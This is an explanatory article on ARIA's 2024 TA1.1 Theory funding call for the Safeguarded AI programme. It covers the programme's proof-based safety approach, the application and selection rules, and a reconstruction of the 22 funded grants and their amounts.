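# ARIA's 2024 call for theory proposals in Safeguarded AI (TA1.1): aims, eligibility, budget, grant sizes and funding terms

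## What the call asked researchers to do

TA1.1 Theory was the first funding call of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme that aimed to give AI systems safety guarantees backed by mathematical proof. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened the call on 11 April 2024, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. ARIA wanted researchers to develop precise mathematical ways to describe a part of the world, define what counts as safe in it, and check a proof that an AI system meets that definition.

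ARIA is a public body that funds scientific research. Parliament provided for it in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which lets the agency give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. It was legally established on 25 January 2023. In the UK Government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established* (2023), the then science minister described it as an £800 million venture. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors ARIA, but the agency's Programme Directors largely decide which projects to fund, and each director designs a programme and steers its projects.

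The Programme Director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad". He was a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards we need*, he had spent five years on the idea of using mathematics to make AI reliable. In the launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared the assurances he wanted for AI with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

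In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests alone will be too unreliable to certify future AI systems, because these systems may find and exploit situations outside human experience. He pointed to Go programs that play far above human level and still fail in surprising ways. The programme thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), discussed the two usual checks on AI models. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Both can expose a problem, but neither gives much assurance about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some stated percentage. A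 proof can establish this where sampling alone cannot, though Dalrymple acknowledged that the field commonly considered such guarantees impossible or impracticable.

### The workflow

The thesis describes a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools and checks that stands between an AI system and its use in the world. In outline it was to work like this:

1. People, with help from AI, write a world model, a formal description of the part of reality that matters to the task, including what is uncertain about it. For a power grid this might cover lines, generators, demand and weather.
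2. They write a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Human auditors review the model and the specification.
3. An AI system proposes a controller, the component that will choose the actions, along with a proof certificate, a record of the argument that this controller meets the specification in this world model.
4. A trusted checker goes through the certificate and accepts or rejects it. Only a controller with an accepted certificate goes into use.

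In Dalrymple's sample specification, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The specification needs a world model because it mostly describes events in the world rather than the controller's inputs and outputs.

Certificates make the division of labour possible because finding an argument can be far harder than checking one. For example, it may take a while to find the factors 83 and 97, which show that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim without trusting whoever found them. ARIA relied on this asymmetry. In *Clarification questions*, its answers to applicants, it accepted that machine learning is unsound and made the checker responsible for soundness. The drawback is that the AI may fail to find a proof for a controller that is safe. ARIA accepted this too,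 and hoped that growing AI capabilities would keep the method useful.

The checker cannot verify that the world model is correct. If the engineers forgot that floods can knock out a substation, a valid certificate will give no protection against floods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the month after the call opened, says the model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, but it does not require a complete model of the world. Human auditors must judge whether a model meets that standard, so the modelling language had to be readable by people as well as by proof software. TA1.1 was responsible for meeting this demand, probably the hardest in the scheme.

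### Why theory came first

In April 2024 the programme had three technical areas, and ARIA planned separate calls for the parts outside TA1.1.

| Part | Planned work |
|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | The languages for models, specifications and certificates |
| TA1.2 Backend | Software to store models, track versions and check proofs |
| TA1.3 Human-computer interface | Tools for writing and auditing models and specifications |
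| TA2 Machine learning | AI that helps write models, searches for proofs and trains controllers; methods for collective decisions about risk |
| TA3 Applications | Demonstrations in sectors such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials |

Later in 2024 Dalrymple, in a revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024), moved the work on collective decisions into a new area, TA1.4.

TA1 addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, TA2 the objection that training an AI system to meet such a specification would never be worthwhile, and TA3 the objection that no one would use the result. If the first objection is right, the other two hardly matter, because the backend would have nothing to implement and the AI systems would have no language in which to write their proofs. ARIA explained in its call document, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that it started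 with TA1.1 because most of the programme thesis depended on whether work towards the TA1.1 objectives made progress. Starting there also meant spending a fairly small sum, about 6% of the programme's budget, on the assumption that most of the rest depended on.

### One definition for several languages

ARIA asked researchers to define the syntax and formal semantics of one or more languages. Syntax meant the operators for building large models out of small ones, and data structures that software can store and track across versions. Formal semantics give each expression an exact mathematical meaning, so that an engineer and a proof checker interpret a model the same way. Teams of people, and later AI systems, would use the languages to write world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates.

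ARIA hoped the projects would together produce a single dissertation-length definition that the rest of the programme could use as its reference. One Creator, ARIA's word for an individual or team it funds, would lead the writing in a planned second phase. ARIA expected a standout candidate to emerge from the researchers in the first phase. The programme later changed direction, but Nora Ammann still promised a reference definition in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*.

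Dalrymple based this aim on Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases and the query language SQL. Codd supplied a general form for records, and companies decided what to record in it. Dalrymple wanted the same for uncertain knowledge, a "meta-ontology" in which experts could define their own models, and he ruled out any fixed catalogue of what exists.

### What the languages had to express

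The call's list of desired features runs over three pages and names dozens of mathematical formalisms. ARIA did not expect any applicant to know them all. It thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling is split into groups unfamiliar with one another's concepts. The items are worded with different strength, perhaps deliberately. World models "should" combine several kinds of uncertainty and be composable, and the language "should" support version control, while most other items are things it "could" do.

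The list opens with the kinds of system that a world model might describe: differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, hybrid systems and probabilistic models (in which ARIA included large language models). Differential equations alone are not enough to describe a power grid, for example. They suit its voltage, which varies continuously, but a circuit breaker is either open or shut. A hybrid system has both sorts of behaviour.

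ARIA asked researchers to represent three kinds of uncertainty. Probability covers cases with known odds, such as a transformer with a measured failure rate. Nondeterminism covers possibilities without odds, such as what the operator of a neighbouring grid will decide to do. Partiality means that a process may give no result, because it never finishes or its assumptions contradict each other. ARIA explained that partiality turns probabilities into "subprobabilities", which may add up to less than 1. If a forecasting program returns "high demand" 60% of the time, "low demand" 30% of the time and no result the other 10% of the time, its probabilities add up to 0.9.

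Dalrymple objected to replacing all nondeterminism with probabilities, because some of those probabilities would have no basis. Some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, nor even a standard measure from which to define a uniform one. The call therefore offered the credal set as a baseline. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. A controller is correct only if the probability of harm stays within the limit for every model in the class.

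Suppose engineers have two candidate models of a grid and cannot tell which is right. The controller causes harm with probability 0.2% under model A and 0.8% under model B.

| Limit on harm | Model A (0.2%) | Model B (0.8%) | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | met | met | met |
| 0.5% | met | not met | not met |

Adding mixtures of A and B doesn't change the result, since every mixture gives a figure between 0.2% and 0.8%. An engineer who gave the two models equal weight would get an average of exactly 0.5% and pass the controller under the stricter limit. The controller fails under the rule for the whole class, because nothing justifies the equal weights. The engineers can then improve the controller or gather evidence that rules out model B. The drawback of this caution is that each doubtful model they add to the class can make the limit harder to meet, but never easier.

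ARIA also wanted researchers to be able to compose models of different kinds. For example, a grid may switch from normal to emergency operation, with different rules in each mode. Models of two neighbouring grids may run side by side and must use the same value for the power flowing between the grids. The output of one model may also set the parameters of another, as when a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity.

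The languages could also state and verify that two models behave identically, that one is a sound simplification of the other, or that they differ by no more than a known amount. If an hour-by-hour model of the grid allows for everything that a second-by-second model can do, an upper limit on harm proved for the hourly model also holds for the detailed one, and proving it this way takes much less computation. A failure in the hourly model doesn't prove that the detailed model can fail, because the failure may come from behaviour that the detailed model excludes.

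For certificates, the call described claims that compare the probabilities of events at different times. Dalrymple gave the typical form: for every θ in a set Θ, if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that B holds at t₁ lies between l(θ) and u(θ). The language could accept at least two kinds of certificate and leave room for more. One kind listed, the supermartingale, gives each state of the system a non-negative number that on average never rises as the system runs. If the number starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every dangerous state, the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1%. A neural network can learn such a function, and a checker then only has to confirm those properties. The controllers are neural networks too, so ARIA also wanted a language that could handle a network of 100 million parameters and still support reasoning about its internal structure.

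ARIA wanted version control to do more than track successive changes to a shared file. When an engineer replaces one transformer in the grid model, the change should carry through to the whole model and require only a matching repair to the certificate. Otherwise, every small correction would require a new proof for the entire grid, and people would soon stop correcting their models.

### The "plausibly critical" test, and what lay outside the call

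No project had to deliver all of this, but each had to tackle a problem that was "plausibly critical" to TA1.1. ARIA defined this as a problem for which it appeared reasonably likely that the best plan for achieving TA1.1 might well require solving it. The plan did not have to exist yet. ARIA welcomed narrow projects, provided that their teams worked with the others towards a unified result.

One of the draft questions attached to the thesis, from a workshop in December 2023, was whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could yield a safety proof for the whole. If they could, that would help almost any version of the plan, since nobody is likely to prove something as large as a national grid safe all at once. ARIA later funded "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Judging by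 its title, the project covers one type of certificate for one type of specification.

The definition contains two qualifiers ("reasonably likely" and "might well"), and a good mathematician could probably argue that a great many problems meet it. That is defensible for exploratory theory, since a stricter test would have required ARIA to know the solution in advance. But it did not settle whether the separate pieces of work would fit together, and it left most of that difficulty to the second phase.

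ARIA did not want proposals that claimed to meet every objective at once. It was also not yet looking for software, except for experimental mathematics, theory developed in a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs), or early research code to demonstrate a new idea. Proposals could include a proof checker but not an automatic procedure for finding proofs, because ARIA expected TA2's AI systems to find them. Makers of videos, tutorials and other teaching material could apply if they would spend substantial time explaining the programme's more arcane mathematics to engineers.

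ARIA favoured certain branches of mathematics, many of them from category theory, which studies how structures combine, but would consider others. It was less flexible about the basic approach to modelling, and was "unlikely to be interested" in work with substantial conceptual friction with probabilistic or causal modelling. This may be because the sample specification limits a probability and compares what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened had it done nothing.

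## Who could apply, and how proposals were chosen

Dalrymple invited proposals from individuals, universities, research institutes, companies of any size, charities and public research bodies. He was also keen on arrangements that are rare in universities, such as putting an early-career researcher in charge of a project or paying for more than 80% of a senior academic's time.

The main exclusion was for conflicts of interest. In its general answers on funding, ARIA (2024) barred its own staff, their family members, and any entity in which one of them was a board director or a "person of significant control", which in UK company law usually means someone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. People could apply without their employer's consent, but ARIA needed that consent before agreeing to fund work there.

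A university could submit any number of proposals, and one person could submit two, as long as each described a distinct project. The projects could complement each other. ARIA's list of Dalrymple's Creators includes three projects with leads at the University of Oxford.

Dalrymple discouraged joint proposals from more than one institution, or from groups that were unlikely to work together about once a week. All the TA1.1 teams would meet every quarter anyway, so a consortium within a single project may have seemed unnecessary. Joint proposals were still allowed, and one of the selected projects, on a logic for verifying machine learning, had one lead at Southampton and Heriot-Watt and another at Strathclyde. In a joint bid, one applicant had to take the lead and name the others as subcontractors or sub-grantees.

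ARIA held no event for applicants looking for partners. It advised them to describe the missing expertise in their proposals and said it might introduce them to someone suitable. The programme's current cybersecurity call has a teaming platform where applicants can find each other.

### Applicants from outside the UK

ARIA mainly wanted to fund people based in the UK, but an applicant from abroad could count as a "UK Applicant" if they sought to set up operations in the UK, would do most of the research there, and had a credible plan for managing this within the programme's duration. A UK subsidiary did not have to exist when the funding began. An eligible ARIA award at an approved UK research organisation could also help researchers who wanted to move to the UK get a Global Talent visa.

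Other foreign applicants had to show that funding them would increase the programme's net impact in the UK. Dalrymple would compare each of their proposals with the next best one from a UK organisation or individual. For example, if only one place remained and a team in Tallinn and a slightly weaker team in Leeds had both proposed work on the same problem, the Leeds team might well win, because its grant would also build expertise in Britain. The Tallinn team would have a much better case if no British applicant had offered to work on that problem.

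ARIA did select some foreign teams. Its list includes one project with a lead at the University of Pisa and two with leads at Tallinn University of Technology. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) put the non-UK share of all its funding at 9.9% by value, with Italy and Estonia among the countries.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024), the guidelines for writing a proposal, could have misled these applicants. A note in it gave the maximum project duration as four years. This was probably ARIA's standard wording, because TA1.1 projects had to end by September 2025. A promise to open a London office in the third year would not have helped an application, since the project would have ended by then.

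ARIA has since made the rule more specific. It now requires the vast majority of applicants to do more than half of the project in the UK, measured by both cost and staff time, though it can still make exceptions.

### The four-page proposal

ARIA normally selects projects in two stages. Applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. For TA1.1, ARIA skipped the concept paper and allowed more time for the full proposal. Applicants therefore got no early warning that an idea was unsuitable, but they lost little because the full proposal was limited to four pages, one more than a concept paper.

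Diagrams counted towards the four-page limit, but references did not. Applicants had to cover both the research and the team in those pages, so they had little room for background.

Dalrymple asked applicants to define their problem with several formal criteria, precise enough to encode, in principle, in a proof assistant such as Lean 4. One applicant asked what this could mean when the task was to design a language. ARIA replied that applicants should state the theorems they hoped to prove, the kind that would be a paper's main result if the project succeeded. It gave the example of a theorem from a paper on "sound and complete" certificates for randomised programs. Certificates are sound if the checker accepts them only for true claims, and complete if every true claim of the relevant kind has one. A team could promise to prove both properties for a class of power-grid models, and anyone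 could later check whether it had. "A more expressive language for power grids" would be a poor criterion, because a team could claim that almost any result met it.

Applicants then had to mention related work and identify the criteria it did not meet. They also had to compare two or three possible approaches to the problem rather than promote one. ARIA's ideal answer would take three variations on a new idea that look equally good at first, show why one is worse, and set out the trade-offs between the other two. Applicants could leave the choice between those two open, with specific questions to investigate during the project.

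ARIA suggested that proposals give roughly equal space to one or two new concepts, the criteria for success, and the alternatives and their shortcomings. That probably meant about a page for each, with the last page for the plan and the team.

Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from what they would do without ARIA's money, since a funder gains little by paying for research that would happen anyway. This requirement was hard to reconcile with some of the other criteria. Dalrymple regarded preliminary results as a good sign, and his reviewers looked for deep knowledge of the problem, which people mostly acquire through their normal research. The safest choice was perhaps a project that applied a team's existing methods to a problem it would not otherwise have studied. For example, a group that proves things about randomised programs could try to extend its proofs to systems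 whose probabilities are only partly known.

The project plan had to state what the team would achieve in the first 3, 6 and 12 months, and at the end if the project ran longer. Applicants also listed the known technical risks and any assumptions the plan relied on.

In the team section of the proposal, ARIA asked who would do the work and what share of their time they would spend on it. Dalrymple encouraged people to commit most of their time where they could. Applicants could budget for a postdoctoral researcher they had not yet found. ARIA preferred short biographies to CVs, and asked applicants why no other team would be more effective. It also asked which skills they lacked but would like to see elsewhere in TA1.1, so even an unsuccessful proposal could help Dalrymple see what the programme needed.

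Even a capable team's proposal could be unsuitable if it described a complete language in detail, because ARIA expected solutions to be tentative at this stage, or if it presented work that was mostly finished. ARIA had also ruled out running methods on edge devices (small computers built into equipment) for TA1.1. Applicants who hoped to become lead author of the programme's reference definition could use the proposal to explain how they would coordinate the other teams, with or without a research project of their own.

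Because outside experts would read the proposals, ARIA advised applicants to leave out commercially sensitive information and anything they might want to patent. Applicants could note that such material existed, and ARIA might sign a confidentiality agreement if it shortlisted them. They also answered administrative questions online, outside the page limit, about costs, existing intellectual property, other funding for the same work, legal or ethical restrictions, and conflicts of interest.

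### Screening, review and selection

ARIA first checked each proposal's format and scope, verified the applicant's identity, and looked for national security risks and conflicts of interest. If a proposal clearly broke the format rules or fell outside the scope, ARIA rejected it without a full review. Dalrymple and expert reviewers assessed the rest against six criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewers looked for |
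|---|---|
| Worth shooting for | A unique contribution to the programme's set of projects, at a realistic cost and pace |
| Differentiated | An innovative approach, distinct from what others were funding or developing |
| Well-defined | Feasible research with a strong rationale, clear tasks and a sensible plan for managing the team |
| Responsible | Major ethical, legal and regulatory risks, with workable plans to reduce them |
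| Intrinsic motivation | Deep knowledge, advanced skills and a real wish to do the work, with a mix of disciplines |
| Benefit to the UK | For non-UK applicants only: a clear case that the UK would gain |

Dalrymple gave no weights for these criteria. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning they would be very strong on some criteria and weaker on others. That probably helped mathematicians applying alone, who could hardly offer a mix of disciplines. ARIA's list of selected projects includes several with a single named researcher.

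ARIA's general account of how it selects projects, dated June 2024, describes the rest of the procedure (ARIA, 2024). At least three experts besides the Programme Director review each full proposal. At least two of them must come from outside ARIA, and at least one reviewer must be based in the UK. They score each criterion and then give the proposal an overall score, which is a judgement rather than a sum or average. No expert can advance or reject a proposal, and the expert review has no pass or fail result.

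The director and the reviewers then meet to discuss the proposals. For TA1.1, Dalrymple also planned to talk to shortlisted applicants about any critical questions. The director then writes what ARIA calls a "hypothesis of the optimal portfolio", an argument for funding a particular set of projects together. This argument is tested at a formal selection meeting, the director may revise it, and ARIA's chief executive approves the final choice. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director leads its evaluation, and the first has no access to the information involved.

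### A portfolio or a ranking?

ARIA gives directors this much freedom because it wants the projects to serve a common aim. Suppose the three highest-scoring proposals all dealt with the same type of certificate, and a slightly weaker one dealt with version control. A funder that could support only three projects and chose strictly by score would have nobody working on version control. TA1.1 needed both, and its parts had to fit together, so there was a stronger case for choosing the projects as a portfolio than there would be with unrelated grants.

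The same freedom made the outcome hard for applicants to predict. They could not know whether their contribution was unique without seeing the other proposals, and a good proposal could fail because someone else had submitted a similar one. A rejected applicant might not learn that this was the reason, since ARIA's feedback in 2024 ranged from general themes to comments on the individual application, depending on the stage and the number of applications. ARIA now gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback. There was also no obvious place to appeal. In the official notice for Dalrymple's call, ARIA entered "Not Applicable" under the heading for a review body and referred readers to the ARIA Act.

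The programme itself is also at risk if its director misjudges what it needs, because the mistake can affect every project at once and the reviewers have no power to stop it. ARIA's internal checks probably work better against favouritism than against this kind of error, because projects are judged at the selection meeting against objectives that the director largely chose.

Selection did not guarantee a lasting place in the programme. In November 2025 the mathematician John Baez wrote in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan, and that all but a few of the theory teams had been cut off from the main project and left free to do whatever they wanted. Baez was describing the change more than criticising it. It disadvantaged researchers who had turned away from their usual work to fit the programme, as the application required, though a director who learns that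 a plan is wrong should be able to change it.

On balance, the portfolio approach suited TA1.1, but it didn't cause much of the uncertainty applicants faced. ARIA could have told every rejected applicant whether the problem was quality, scope or overlap with another project, without limiting Dalrymple's freedom to choose.

### From opening to contract

Dalrymple planned to go from an open call to signed agreements in less than five months.

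| Date in 2024 | Planned step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Call opens | 0 |
| 28 May, noon | Deadline for proposals | 47 |
| 24 June | Review of full proposals | 74 |
| 10 July | Applicants learn the result | 90 |
| About 4 September | Latest expected signature | 146 |

Applicants had to send any questions at least four days before the deadline. Decisions were due 43 days after it, but selection was still provisional at that point. Dalrymple expected to hold an hour-long call with each successful applicant's lead researcher within ten working days. ARIA and the applicant then had to agree the activities, milestones and budget while ARIA carried out due diligence. They had eight weeks from the decision to complete these steps and sign the agreement. Since the funding ran only to September 2025, each month of delay would have cut the research time by about a twelfth.

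At least one project started close to schedule. The University of Strathclyde's *Grants* page lists its part of the project on verifying machine learning as running from 12 September 2024, eight days after the latest planned signing date, to 31 August 2025.

One project is not enough to judge how the others fared, and ARIA fell behind schedule elsewhere. It aimed to have six programmes in delivery by December 2024, but only three were under way by the end of March 2025. ARIA said it had adapted its timelines after early lessons from tendering. Its list of the TA1.1 teams omits the award dates and the number of applications, so readers can't use it to work out an applicant's chance of success.

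## How much to ask for, and what was awarded

ARIA set no maximum for a single proposal. When applicants asked about one, ARIA replied that the £3.5 million for the first year included VAT (value added tax) where it applied, and that it expected to make 10 to 16 awards. Ten equal awards would be £350,000 each, and sixteen about £219,000. These averages were only a rough guide for applicants, because ARIA did not ask for projects of similar size, and a mathematician working alone needs far less than a team with several postdoctoral researchers.

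The official notice for Dalrymple's call gave its value as £2.9 million excluding VAT. Adding VAT at 20% brings this to £3.48 million, nearly the same as the call's budget. ARIA described the £2.9 million as an estimate and kept the option of adding money, work and time to any award.

### What applicants could charge

ARIA paid 100% of a project's eligible costs. For universities this meant the full economic cost, which includes the project's share of buildings, services and administration. If that cost is £250,000, a funder that pays only 80% leaves the university to find £50,000. ARIA said it paid in full partly because some universities can cover such a gap more easily than others. A university could still ask for less, and it had to show how it had calculated its overheads.

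Applicants outside universities could charge overheads in two ways. They could add a flat 25% of their labour costs and 5% of their external costs, or they could use their own overhead rate if they had evidence for it. For a small company with £100,000 of labour and £10,000 of external costs, the flat option works out like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour | £100,000 |
| External costs | £10,000 |
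| Overhead on labour (25%) | £25,000 |
| Overhead on external costs (5%) | £500 |
| **Total before VAT** | **£135,500** |
| VAT at 20%, if due | £27,100 |
| **Total with VAT** | **£162,600** |

The flat option suits this company if its real overheads are £25,500 or less. If the project's share of rent, insurance and accounting comes to £40,000, the flat option would leave £14,500 uncovered, and the company would do better to document its own rate.

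The company could not add a profit because ARIA paid no profit on grants. ARIA allowed a profit of up to 10% on contracts, but every TA1.1 award in its published files is a grant.

Applicants had to include VAT in the total because ARIA was not registered for it and could not reclaim it. In the example, ARIA would pay £27,100 more for the same research. ARIA told applicants to get their own tax advice. A mistake could leave a small team with a bill of that size.

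ARIA otherwise allowed a broad range of costs. Applicants could include patent costs where relevant and budget for a specialist whose salary was above their organisation's normal scale, though ARIA checked that salaries were reasonable. They could also include a PhD student's stipend and fees, but ARIA would consider paying for a whole PhD only if the project covered most of it, which a one-year project could not do. For computing, ARIA preferred to pay for cloud services because the projects were short. It welcomed contributions from an applicant's own organisation but did not require them.

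Applicants sent a summary of their costs with the proposal, and ARIA asked for a detailed breakdown before signing. ARIA reimbursed only actual costs, in arrears, so applicants had little to gain from inflating their budgets.

### The 22 projects

Dalrymple's list of TA1.1 Creators contains 22 funded projects, six more than the most ARIA had expected to fund. Universities lead 16, 13 in the UK and three abroad. Small organisations lead four, and independent researchers lead the other two. At least nine of the 22 titles use terms from category theory, which fits the preference ARIA expressed in the call.

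The list gives no amounts, but every quarter ARIA publishes its contracts and grants over £25,000. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September contains 21 different grants that fit this call, and the one for October to December contains one more. The entries name the recipients but not the projects, so the table below matches grants to projects by institution. Where the entries do not distinguish between two projects at one institution, the table shows both possible amounts. All the grants are for 12 months except the one marked.

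| Project | Lead institution | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | Topos Research UK | £475,116, plus £304,866 to Topos US |
| Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI | Oxford | £682,304 (24 months) |
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Birmingham | £596,349 |
| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | £345,117, probably through Ashgro Inc |
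| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | £334,686 |
| ULTIMATE: Universal Stochastic Modelling, Verification and Synthesis Framework | York | £306,617 |
| Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams for Categories of Probabilistic Processes | University College London (UCL) | £288,733 or £259,273 |
| Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | UCL and Cornell | £288,733 or £259,273 |
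| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Southampton/Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | £257,391, to Strathclyde |
| SAINT: Formal certification of AI agents in the world | Oxford | £243,317 |
| A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions | Sussex | £230,434 |
| Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs | Kent | £225,508 |
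| Safety: Core representation underlying safeguarded AI | Edinburgh | £225,169 |
| String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic | Tallinn University of Technology | £148,460 or £84,309 |
| Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets | Tallinn University of Technology | £148,460 or £84,309 |
| Event Structures as World Models | Bristol | £136,977 |
| Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI | Manchester | £97,228 |
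| Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes | Oxford | £89,484 |
| Philosophical Applied Category Theory | Independent researcher | £67,750 or £51,560 |
| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Independent researcher | £67,750 or £51,560 |
| Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics | Pisa | £64,560 |
| Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Hashberg Ltd | No entry |

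Some of these matches are less certain than others. Ashgro probably received the money for ALTER, because Ashgro has no project on Dalrymple's list and ALTER has a project but no grant in its own name. Topos has two grants, signed on the same day, but only one project. Strathclyde's grant may also cover the work at Southampton and Heriot-Watt, as neither has a separate entry. Hashberg may be missing from the files because it received £25,000 or less.

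ARIA's July to September file also lists the £89,484 Oxford grant twice, with the same date. Counting both entries would give Oxford four grants for its three TA1.1 projects, so the second is almost certainly a duplicate, and the totals below exclude it.

The University of Oxford announced its three grants in *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. The largest went to Sam Staton, who uses category theory to study how statistical models combine. Alessandro Abate's SAINT project builds on existing methods for producing certificates about how autonomous systems behave. Nobuko Yoshida is extending session types, which are rules for the messages that programs exchange, to programs whose behaviour is uncertain.

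Oxford gave the amounts as £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, about £1 million in total. In January 2025 it corrected the first figure from £480,000, and the new figure matches ARIA's file. The other two differ slightly from ARIA's £243,317 and £89,484. Oxford's £234,000 for SAINT may be £243,000 with two digits swapped.

### Did all the money come from this call?

Safeguarded AI had other funding calls, so a grant from the programme is not necessarily a TA1.1 grant, but the dates identify 21 of the 22 as TA1.1 grants. ARIA signed those 21 after competitions and before 2 October 2024, when TA1.1 was the only competition in the programme that had closed. ARIA accepted proposals for TA3, the applications part of the programme, until 2 October, and Dalrymple opened the TA1.4 call on 15 October.

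The exception is UCL's second grant, for £259,273, which ARIA signed on 19 November. It very probably belongs here too, because UCL has two projects on the TA1.1 list and the grant runs for 12 months, like nearly all the others.

The totals below exclude four grants that the programme made soon afterwards to several of the same universities. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for January to March lists 15-month grants of £460,329 to York, £623,522 to Birmingham and £769,154 to Oxford, which appear to come from later calls. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June lists a 36-month grant of £283,061 to Edinburgh, with no technical area given.

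ARIA signed seven agreements by the planned date of about 4 September 2024, another 14 between 9 and 27 September, and UCL's second grant 11 weeks late. This was fairly good for a new agency dealing with about 20 recipients at once.

### A total well above £3.5 million

The 22 grants add up to £5,515,208, which is 58% more than the £3.5 million ARIA had announced. Oxford's 24-month grant accounts for only a little of the difference, since counting half of it towards the second year still leaves a first-year total of about £5.17 million. VAT cannot explain the excess either, because the July to September amounts exclude it and adding any would increase the total.

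The 21 projects with known grants received an average of about £263,000, or £246,000 if only half of Oxford's 24-month grant is counted. Both figures are well within the range of £219,000 to £350,000 implied by the call, and far above the £159,000 or so that comes from dividing £3.5 million by 22 projects. ARIA therefore made room for the extra projects by spending more than £3.5 million, not by making all of them smaller.

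The files give no reason for this. ARIA had planned another £1.9 million for Phase 2, which would have brought the total for both phases to £5.4 million, close to the amount it committed in 2024. It may have used the Phase 2 money early because it had more good proposals than expected. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since only one of the grants was meant to last into a second year.

Eight projects received less than £219,000, ten were within the £219,000 to £350,000 range, and three received more. The median project, at Sussex, received £230,434. Topos received £779,982 across two grants, about 15 times as much as the smaller of the two grants to independent researchers. The three largest projects received 37% of the money.

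The £350,000 average was not a limit. Birmingham received £596,349 for a single year, about a sixth of the call's budget. Anyone who cut a £500,000 project down to fit the average may have done so unnecessarily. ARIA was also willing to go through a full competition and contract for smaller grants that covered little more than the cost of one researcher.

About two thirds of the money went to UK universities and about a quarter to organisations outside universities. The three projects at Pisa and Tallinn received £297,000 between them, and the two independent researchers received £119,000. Grants to the foreign universities and Topos US make up 11% of the total, close to the 9.9% of all its funding that ARIA reported going abroad in 2024–25. Ashgro appears to be American as well, and including it would raise the foreign share to 17%.

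These are the amounts ARIA agreed to pay, and a team that spent less would have received less. The Glasgow Lab seems to have spent roughly what it planned. Its grant averages about £27,900 a month, and ARIA paid it £28,827 in February 2025 and £29,242 in March.

### Later extensions

ARIA later added large sums to the two Topos grants. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March lists another 12 months and £597,300 for Topos Research UK, bringing the total to £1,072,446. The total before this addition was £475,146, within £30 of the original TA1.1 grant, so this is clearly the same agreement. The newer figures include VAT and the original did not, which suggests that this grant carried no VAT.

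ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June shows that in May 2026 ARIA extended the same grant by 14 months and raised it to £1,925,340. ARIA also added £376,814 to the American grant, bringing it to £994,002. Before that, the American grant must have been £617,188, about twice its original value, so ARIA had probably increased it once already.

| Recipient | Grant in 2024 | Total by May 2026 |
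|---|---|---|
| Topos Research UK | £475,116 | £1,925,340 |
| Topos US | £304,866 | £994,002 |
| Both | £779,982 | £2,919,342 |

By then the two Topos grants were worth more than four fifths of the original £3.5 million budget. With these increases, the grants that began under TA1.1 total at least £7.6 million. The true total may be higher, because ARIA's files include an amendment only if it is worth more than half of the original agreement. The additions paid for more work as well as more time, so they are a poor guide to what the first year of theory cost.

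Topos also had two separate 27-month contracts, worth £1,439,364 and £1,140,529, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September. They are almost certainly for software, because Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the TA1.2 and TA1.3 calls, gives 27 months as the planned length of the TA1.2 software projects.

### Theory's share of the programme

The grants ARIA signed in 2024 raised theory's share of the programme's £59 million from the planned 6% to about 9%.

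ARIA planned to spend much more on the other parts of the programme. It expected to divide £14.2 million among three to six teams for software and user interfaces. Dalrymple intended to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for machine learning, but ARIA later cancelled that plan. Even if six teams shared the software and interface money, each would receive an average of about £2.4 million over 27 to 30 months. That is roughly £1 million a year, about four times the yearly average for a theory project.

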